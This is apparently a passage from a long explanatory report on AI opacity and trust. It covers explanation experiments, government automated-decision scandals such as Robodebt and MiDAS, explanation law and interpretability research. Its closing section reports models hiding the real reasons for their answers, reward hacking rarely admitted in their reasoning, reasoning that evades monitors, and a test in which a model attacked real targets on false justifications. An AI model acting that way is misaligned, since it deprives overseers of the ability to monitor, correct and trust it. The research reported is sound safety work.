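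Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d. Exaggeration probably has a smaller effect than the failure itself, so suppose its effect size is only 0.1. Each group would then need 1,600 people, and the four main groups would need 6,400 in total. If a third of the participants did not return after a month, the researchers would have to start with 9,600, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

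So far, the experiments support only part of the criticism of the press. Reports of AI failures do lower people's opinion of other AI systems, but the benefit articles were based on real reporting, and readers drew the wider conclusion themselves. Journalists would probably spread some distrust of AI even if they never exaggerated.

### One article and years of coverage

Everyone in these experiments had heard about AI before. The people Hoes and Gilardi showed no headlines had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, so the experiment measured the effect of five more headlines. The first warning someone reads may affect them much more than the fiftieth.

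The participants were also usually paid to read what the researchers gave them, and they answered questions alone. Outside the experiment, they might have skipped the article or argued about it with a friend. According to the social amplification of risk framework, such conversations help turn a small event into a large fear, and experiments on isolated readers leave them out.

Whether effects accumulate depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose one alarming story a month raises a reader's concern by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. If the effect is gone by the next story, concern never rises by more than 0.25 points. If half of it remains after each month, the rise eventually levels off at 0.5 points (0.25/(1 − 0.5)). If nine-tenths remains, the rise levels off at 2.5 points, enough to take someone from mild unease to near the top of the scale. The same result on the day of the experiment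 could therefore mean that years of coverage have almost no effect or a very large one. A second questionnaire a month later would narrow the range considerably, but neither Longoni and her co-authors nor Hoes and Gilardi reported one.

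## Experiments on why unexplained machine decisions trouble people

Nearly everyone in the experiments on news reports read about a failure or a threat, so those experiments cannot show whether people mind an unexplained decision that nobody has called wrong. Other researchers have described an ordinary decision, made by either a person or an algorithm, and asked people how well they understood it. Most of these studies measured trust or willingness to use the system rather than fear.

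### Doctors and algorithms

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people on why patients resist medical AI even though it often outperforms doctors.

Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the examination process, wrote an explanation of it, and then rated their understanding again. People who find they have little to write usually lower their rating. In an early version of the research, the average fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the dermatologist, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. Participants had overestimated their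 understanding of the doctor more than their understanding of the algorithm.

The researchers then showed some participants a simple diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. Without the diagram, willingness to use the service averaged 5.18 for a doctor and 4.61 for an algorithm. With it, the averages were 5.32 and 5.31, so the reluctance to use the algorithm had vanished. In a similar experiment, the reluctance only halved. Participants who saw the diagram felt they understood the algorithm almost as well as the doctor, yet they still preferred the doctor by 0.58 points, so they must have had other reasons too. The Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It* lists some that people give. They think medical AI performs worse than doctors, ignores what is unique about each patient and cannot be held responsible for its mistakes in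 the same way.

Cadario and colleagues also tested two Google advertisements for a skin cancer app, which together appeared 14,013 times. One said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and people clicked on it 3.29 per cent of the times it appeared. The other said that the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour, and people clicked on it 6.36 per cent of the time. Such a short phrase can hardly have taught anyone how the algorithm works. It probably changed people's feeling of understanding, which is also what the ratings measured.

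### Reading other minds

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found the same pattern outside medicine. In three experiments with about 400 people each, half the participants rated their understanding of a decision straight away, and the other half had to explain the decision in detail first. The table shows the average ratings out of 7.

| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Person, explained first | Algorithm, explained first |
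|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prisoner will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant is | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows disease | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

When people had to explain the decision, most of the difference in ratings between judge and algorithm disappeared, as did most of the difference between radiologist and algorithm. The difference shrank less for recruiters. People were told to write "GAP" wherever they could not explain something, which probably lowered all the ratings, but that does not account for why ratings fell more for humans than for algorithms.

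A failed explanation, however, does not prove that the original confidence was misplaced. Most people can recognise a friend's voice, but few could describe how they do it. Similarly, someone might predict a judge's decisions fairly well without being able to list the steps. The low ratings for the parole algorithm were also sensible, because the algorithm was COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret.

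Bonezzi and colleagues think the overconfidence arises because people assume that other humans make decisions much as they would themselves. They call this projection. To test it, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. Those told it was easy rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 for the others. The two groups' ratings for an algorithm hardly differed, at 3.96 and 3.99. In another experiment, first writing about how they differed from a radiologist lowered people's rating of their understanding of the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no significant effect.

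*Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* reports a further experiment in which participants imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them after a video interview. Trust in the decision averaged 4.05 for the recruiter and 2.88 for the algorithm. In the statistical analysis, the feeling of understanding accounted for 0.44 of that 1.17-point gap, or a little over a third. The experiment did not identify what caused the rest.

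Projection does not always lead people to prefer a human decision-maker. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that someone inclined to hire people like themselves may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so prefer the algorithm.

### Whether people apply a double standard

People do demand more explanation from machines, though they also want it from humans. In three more experiments in the *Supplemental Materials*, participants rated how much a decision-maker should have to explain itself. The average ratings were 5.79 for a sentencing algorithm and 5.17 for a judge; 5.66 for a hiring algorithm and 4.73 for a recruiter; and 5.77 for a diagnostic algorithm and 5.43 for a radiologist.

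Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that demands for transparency hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. According to Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, they reason that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent.

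Psychologists have good evidence that people can invent reasons for their choices without knowing it. Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A judge's written reasons may likewise not be the real ones. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society could lose out by demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom "we delude ourselves to understand".

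Hill argues that the worry could be justified even if humans and algorithms are equally transparent, because two decision-makers can be equally hard to understand and still pose different risks. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms, but only in two kinds of situation.

Officials and programs differ in how their mistakes repeat. If a welfare office decides 100,000 claims and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, it makes 5,000 mistakes. If many officials shared the work and erred independently, a second official reviewing those 5,000 cases would get about 250 of them wrong again. If one program made all the decisions, running it again on the same data would repeat all 5,000 mistakes. Real officials share prejudices, so their figure would be higher than 250. Engineers who find a program's fault may be able to correct every case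 at once, but the fault is harder to find when nobody can follow how the program reaches its decisions.

People can also question a human being. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the brain is a black box, but notes that patients can ask a doctor about the parts of a decision that matter to them. The paper was published in 2020, before ChatGPT. Patients can now question a chatbot too, though the reasons it gives may not be true.

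Giving a reason also affects what a person does next. People in the face experiment came to prefer the face they had invented a reason for choosing, and they kept picking it over their original choice when researchers later asked them to choose again. A judge who says that age matters in sentencing will face complaints if she ignores it the following week, so her explanation helps others predict her decisions. Many explanations of AI decisions, however, come from a second program that approximates the one making the decisions and has no influence over it.

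A person can also take the blame. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, proposes holding official decisions that use AI to the existing standard of explanation for human decisions. The agency would remain fully responsible, and applicants could question it in ordinary language without having to understand the mathematics. The agency's explanation might not match what the program had done, but the face experiment suggests that people's explanations of their own decisions can be inaccurate too.

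Projection can be useful because human minds resemble one another. A patient can guess, for example, that a radiologist is more likely to miss a faint shadow at the end of a long shift. Similar guesses about machines can fail, as they did when Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT on school mathematics.

These replies justify asking more of machines in some cases, but an explanation is not the only good reason for trust. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. They can rely on its record instead. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, made a similar point about the warning from Bonezzi and colleagues, which assumes that the algorithms are more accurate. It argued that clear evidence of that accuracy would do more to win over a sceptical public.

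### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can make people trust a system more than they should. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and found that it could lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A company could therefore reassure its customers by linking to an explanation, even if few of them read it.

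People who do read explanations can also make mistakes. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge, with advice from an AI program, whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The program was right 98 per cent of the time, so the researchers altered some of its data to produce clear mistakes. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the advice.

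The explanations made the program seem more transparent, and this had two opposite effects. Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases in which people gave up a correct answer to follow bad advice. But people who found the program transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and those beliefs were associated with following bad advice more often. Matschak and colleagues did not find comparable effects when the advice was right. They randomly assigned the explanations but not the beliefs, so they cannot be sure that the beliefs caused the mistakes. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* similarly warns that medical staff using models that emphasise explanation seem to become worse at spotting and correcting major errors.

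In both cases, explanations reduced distrust that would have been useful. Cadario and colleagues' diagram also made people more willing to use an algorithm, which is good if the algorithm is accurate, but it might have worked just as well for an inaccurate one.

### Opacity and the feeling of losing control

The strongest evidence that learning about opacity can trouble people comes from research on government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed about 1,200 people in Britain. Each participant read three short scenarios, about tax, welfare and bail, in versions chosen at random. In some versions, officials did the work. In others, AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but added one of three problems: the AI's decisions were hard to understand, the government could no longer manage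 without it, or people could not properly challenge its decisions.

After each scenario, participants rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". On a scale from 1 to 7, the sense of lost control averaged 4.14 when officials did the work and about 4.50 when AI did it beneficially. It rose to 5.43 when the decisions were hard to understand, to the same level when the government had become dependent on AI, and to 5.36 when people could not challenge the decisions. Trust in government was half a point higher with beneficial AI than with officials, but each of the three problems pushed it below the level for officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of those who read about a problem wanted less AI in government.

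These results suggest that opacity frightens people partly because it makes them feel powerless, which would help explain why polls find so much concern about control. But the text about hard-to-understand decisions also raised concerns about data privacy, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The three problems also had almost the same effect, perhaps because people care equally about all of them, or perhaps because any bad news about government AI would have done the same. A scenario with an unrelated drawback, such as high cost, would have helped settle this.

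### Whether explaining language models reassures people

If people were uneasy mainly because they didn't know how AI works, an explanation should calm them. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested explanations of language models on 500 Americans, who then considered using a chatbot for health questions. One group saw only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others read cards describing particular risks, and some of them first read cards about how the models work, for example that they generate text by probability and that users often cannot trace the text's sources.

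Reading about the risks lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and warnings specific to health lowered it more than general ones. Explanations of how the models work had no significant further effect and, if anything, reduced trust slightly. None of the cards made people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Everyone who read an explanation also read about the risks, so the experiment did not test the effect of an explanation alone.

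The cards probably had a different effect from the skin cancer diagram because they explained why a chatbot goes wrong, while the diagram showed an algorithm taking sensible steps that a patient could follow. An accurate account of an unreliable system should make people more wary of it, so a loss of trust can be a sign that the explanation worked.

Among the people who saw only the disclaimer, trust in language models was highest in those who understood them least. People do not always feel uneasy about a machine they do not understand, and they may first have to notice that they do not understand it.

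## Official records of harm from unexplained automated decisions

People in those experiments only imagined unexplained decisions, but between 2013 and 2020 four governments issued real ones to hundreds of thousands of people. Courts, auditors and public inquiries later documented the harm. Only the Dutch system involved machine learning. The other three used ordinary rules and formulas, but officials kept them secret, could not explain them or ignored people who said the results were wrong.

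### Care hours in Arkansas

Longoni and colleagues' first experiment featured the case of Tammy Dobbs, who had received 56 hours of home care a week for years. Her condition had not improved, but after an assessor visited her in 2016, a computer cut her care to 32 hours. Dobbs told The Verge that neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand why.

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how much help each person got. After that, they still asked more than 280 questions, but a formula used about 60 of the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by the lawyers who sued the state, reported that 47 per cent of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours by May 2016. Officials said that many others had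 gained hours, but the lawyers could not get figures on how large the gains or losses were.

When Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid looked for reasons, nurses told him, "It's not me; it's the computer." According to the fact sheet, senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and did not know of anyone in their department who could explain it. The department also admitted losing the data it had based the hours on.

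The faults came out in federal court in 2016. De Liban asked Brant Fries, who had helped design the system for a non-profit group called interRAI, to work out one plaintiff's category himself. His answer differed from the software's because the state's contractor had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. Fries later found that this had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of recipients, though he denied that it was an error, since New York used the same version. The contractor admitted a separate mistake in the coding of cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Of 196 people who had appealed at one stage, only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

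The formula fits on about 20 printed pages, but recipients did not know it existed until the lawsuit revealed it. After that, the obstacle was a lack of expertise, the second of Burrell's causes. The officials in charge had no more expertise than the claimants.

Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016) reported that the federal judge ruled that the state had not given people adequate notice of the change. In May 2018 a state court barred the method altogether, again because of inadequate notice, according to a timeline by the Arkansas Department of Human Services. Neither court ruled that the formula was a bad way to allocate care, so the state was free to reissue the same method. It did so as an emergency rule, and in 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court found that it had done this properly (Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). The department later paid $460,000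 to settle another lawsuit over cuts in the same programme (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS accused unemployed people in Michigan of fraud, often with no human involvement. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS used logic trees, in which the answer to each question determines the next step.

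One of MiDAS's main faults, described in a court opinion, was that it averaged a person's income over a whole quarter and assigned the average to every week in it. For example, a woman might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose her job and truthfully claim benefits for the other seven weeks. MiDAS would spread her $6,000 over all 13 weeks, so she would appear to have hidden about $462 of income in each week she claimed benefits.

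The system then sent out a questionnaire. MiDAS treated anyone who failed to return it or chose certain multiple-choice answers as guilty of fraud, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910, and the state took his tax refund before conceding that he had been entitled to his benefits, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

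The best-known error rate, 93 per cent of the state's fraud findings, comes from the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). But the reviewers had checked only 22,427 of about 53,600 cases by then, as the Associated Press (2017) reported, and had started with those the computer had decided alone. The full results, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), show that the agency reversed 85 per cent of 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone and 44 per cent of 22,589 in which an investigator was also involved. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent. The headline overstated the overall error rate, but most of the findings were still wrong, and human involvement had only about halved the rate.

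The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with its progress report from three months earlier, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). The agency had by then reversed 6,872 findings that year, all in cases with some staff involvement, and 72 per cent of those findings had relied on averaged wages, which cannot show that a person worked in a particular week.

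The agency could have explained these accusations without understanding a neural network, but it did not explain them properly. FOX 17 (2016) reported that a state audit criticised it for this in April 2016. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people and began refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017). A class action filed in 2015 ended in a further $20 million settlement, which the State of Michigan (2022) announced nine years after the MiDAS accusations began. People whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015 could not share in the settlement because the court held that they had sued too late.

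### Robodebt in Australia

Australia introduced much the same calculation in 2016, a year after Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings. Its Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from the tax office, averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency. A student who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have been earning all year.

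Pursuit's *Without stronger action, Robodebt could happen again* explains that the debt notices did not show how the agency had calculated the debt, and that people had to prove they did not owe it. Senior officials knew before the scheme began that averaging income gave inaccurate results, and the government's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan would probably be unlawful without a change in legislation. The opacity therefore came from secrecy about both the formula and the legal problem.

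In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The Australian National University gives higher totals of A$2 billion and 700,000 people, which may include debts calculated in other ways. Some people did owe money, but the government had no legal right to claim a debt based only on an average, so an error rate would be misleading.

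Victims and journalists had objected within months. ABC's *'This is a joke'* (2017) described a shop worker named Laura who had faced a A$24,000 debt for a year. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was legal. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when a test case brought by legal aid lawyers forced it to concede that one woman's debt was unlawful.

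The Australian government agreed to refund or cancel debts raised under its Robodebt scheme and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "amateurish, rushed and disastrous", according to the University of Wollongong, which also notes that some of the people affected took their own lives.

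### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model from 2013 to 2019 to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The model gave each claim a risk score, which could be higher if the claimant did not have Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials who checked high-scoring claims received no information about why the score was high. All three of Burrell's causes may have applied, since the authority kept the model secret, its staff could not interpret the scores, and the model had learned its weights from data.

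The model helped select which families were checked, but it did not determine what happened to them afterwards. The tax authority often demanded a full year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and the courts allowed this for years. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. An early official estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised many more as victims. Applying this rule would still have ruined families even if officials had fully understood every score.

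The lawyer Eva González Pérez began fighting for a group of these parents in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of them in 2017, and from 2018 the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws exposed much of the scandal with help from two members of parliament. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had done these parents an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the next month and promised each victim at least €30,000. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

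### How much attention the cases got

Some of the most useful journalism on AI and automation covered these cases. In July 2015 Michigan Public (2015) broadcast a lawyer's complaint about "robo-fraud" and reported that in 2014 the state had found more than five times its usual number of fraud cases. The agency stopped issuing automatic findings the following month, though the broadcast may not have been the reason. The term "robo-fraud" was accurate, because a computer was generating the accusations. In Arkansas lawyers found the faults first, and The Verge's article brought them to a national audience in 2018. Readers who came to distrust government algorithms because of these reports had good reason to.

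Coverage was not in proportion to harm. At least a dozen outlets on three continents ran stories about Facebook's bots in the five days to 1 August 2017. Ten days later, Michigan announced that it had wrongly found fraud in about 44,000 cases. Nobody seems to have counted all the articles about either event, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the press "went wild" over the bots. The AI Incident Database holds 39 reports on Robodebt, 14 on Michigan and only two on Arkansas. It relies on submissions, so these figures understate the coverage, especially by local media, but two is still very few for a formula that cut the care of some 4,000 disabled and elderly people.

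### Whether machine learning has done similar harm

In September 2026, KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) summarised an NBC News report that nearly 900 people had lost funding for their daily care. The assessment tool comes from interRAI, the group behind the Arkansas formula, and there is no clear evidence that it uses machine learning. The headline also suggests that the programme's purpose was to remove funding. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reported, when nearly 600 people had lost funding, that 717 more people had gained access to services since the change.

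The harm may still be real. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* announced a lawsuit supported by TechTonic Justice, which De Liban founded after leaving Arkansas.

Some private American health insurers have used a machine-learning program called nH Predict to estimate how long an elderly patient will need care after a hospital stay. The program compares the patient with millions of earlier ones. In 2023 families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had cut off care because of these predictions and that patients who appealed won nine times out of ten. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

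The families' figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, so it is not an error rate for the program. Their complaint put the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2 per cent. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 successes. Those results would show almost nothing about the other 99,800 refusals, partly because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Casey Ross, a journalist who investigated the program, told Marketplace that after his team's reporting, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, barred insurers from making such decisions with their own proprietary algorithms. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026) summarises the work of Jennifer Oliva, a law professor who wants regulators to require safety checks before insurers use the software.

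No court or public inquiry appears to have documented modern machine learning causing harm on the scale of Robodebt. This is only weak evidence that such systems are safer. Fries could rework one woman's assessment during a court hearing because the Arkansas formula was a flowchart. Nobody could do the same with a large neural network, so a similar mistake might never be discovered.

### Legal rights to an explanation

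The American cases mostly concerned due process, which requires the state to give people proper notice and a fair hearing before it takes something from them. European law goes further. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, generally with safeguards such as the right to have a person review the decision.

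The word "solely" could have been a large loophole, since an official who approves whatever the computer suggests is technically involved. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the same court applied this to the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that the credit agency had to explain in plain terms how it had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed trade secrecy, a court or regulator would have to weigh that claim against her rights.

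Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects someone. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is not one of those duties, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so people may be unable to rely on it before then.

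Article 86 of the AI Act would probably not help the victims of another Robodebt, even once it takes full effect. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, as both Robodebt and MiDAS did. Those victims would have to rely on the GDPR, which covers automated decisions however simple the software is.

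## How well today's AI systems can be understood

To learn how a large language model reaches an answer, researchers can study the numbers inside the network or read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This reasoning is usually in ordinary language, but it may leave out the real reason for the answer.

### What researchers can find inside a model

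A single unit in a network often takes part in many unrelated calculations, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity across many units that corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a place or a part of speech. To find features, researchers train a second network to reproduce the first network's activity by combining only a few patterns at a time from a long list. This limit makes each pattern more likely to have a single meaning. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers raised the feature's activity far above its normal level and asked the model about itself, the model generated text describing itself as the bridge.

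Finding a feature shows that a model contains certain information, but not how the model uses it. To learn that, researchers trace circuits, the chains of features or other components that lead from the input to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could either have memorised the answer, Austin, or worked out the state first.

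The researchers replaced part of the network with a stand-in built from features and traced which features activated which others. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together these activated features for the answer "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, and the model used both. To check this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features. The model then answered "Sacramento", which indicates that the Texas features had helped produce the original answer.

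The same research found that the model gave a false account of how it did arithmetic. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum at about 92 and another worked out that the last digit was 5, which together gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to use that method for explaining sums but not for doing them.

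Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper, the stand-in used to study a smaller model chose the same next word as that model only about half the time. The work is also slow. Anthropic wrote that it could take a few hours to understand how a model handles a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours per 50 words, a chain of thought of 50,000 words would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and longer if the difficulty grows faster than the length. These figures are from 2025 and measure different things, so nobody can combine them into one percentage of a model's behaviour that remains unexplained.

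Researchers have explained small models more fully. GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its components detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to suppress "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. Researchers traced this circuit in 2022 and found that it accounted for about 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, takes such results as evidence that networks are "not arbitrary black boxes". But it finds that most detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and that explaining GPT-2 Small is still far from explaining planning or deception in the most advanced models.

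AI may help to close that gap. Programs can now locate circuits automatically, but people still do most of the work of explaining what the parts do, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether AI agents could take over that work on 84 partly artificial circuits. The agents formed a hypothesis about each component, tested it by experiment and wrote an explanation. They produced useful explanations, though none of the four language models behind them was consistently the best. Someone still has to check the explanations, and the addition example shows how plausible a wrong one can be.

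### What the written reasoning leaves out

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for what comes next. It can therefore use its chain of thought as scratch paper. If a calculation is too long for the network to complete in one pass, the model has to write down the intermediate results, where people can read them.

The chain of thought is useful for catching misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when it could see only the actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several rival companies and institutes, calls this kind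 of monitoring promising but imperfect. It warns that the method might be fragile and asks developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning omits the real reason for its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint was probably the reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring that the models could exploit to earn the reward. The models exploited it more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned doing so less than 2 per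 cent of the time.

The chain of thought may still be more reliable than these figures suggest, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. Researchers at Google DeepMind and at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in 2025 that reasoning is much more revealing when a model needs it to do the task. A program could reject a loan application because of one detail, such as a postcode, without writing anything about it, but breaking into a company's computers usually takes many steps, which are harder to leave out of the written reasoning.

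That reassurance depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down, and that amount has risen sharply. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from AISI, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems may be a poor guide to how much planning a model can do without writing it down.

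AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but still struggled to do it consistently over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the results show what they can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

Sometimes a model's reasoning is fully visible and still misleads. In July 2026, while solving a hacking exercise for AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test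 in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

Mythos 5's reasoning contained a clear but incorrect explanation of why the attack was harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. This kind of opacity isn't unique to machines, since the experiment with the swapped photographs showed that people also justify what they have already decided to do.

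### Whether the reasoning stays readable

The pressure that caused language drift in the Facebook bots now acts on far more capable models. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. The model had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked examples. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's scores. A company competing for the highest scores therefore has some reason to accept less readable text.

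Other models have developed odd vocabularies. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "overshadow", "illusions" and "watchers" throughout its reasoning in ways that did not fit their usual meanings. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 models and found that, except in the Claude models, reinforcement learning often made the reasoning unreadable even though the final answers were in good English.

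Nobody is sure whether the gibberish in models' reasoning helps them answer questions. When Jose forced models to continue from only the readable parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the unreadable parts were useful. But when he ran the same questions repeatedly, the less readable attempts were no more accurate than the others. Some of the strange words may be accidental by-products of training, as the Facebook bots' "to me" probably was.

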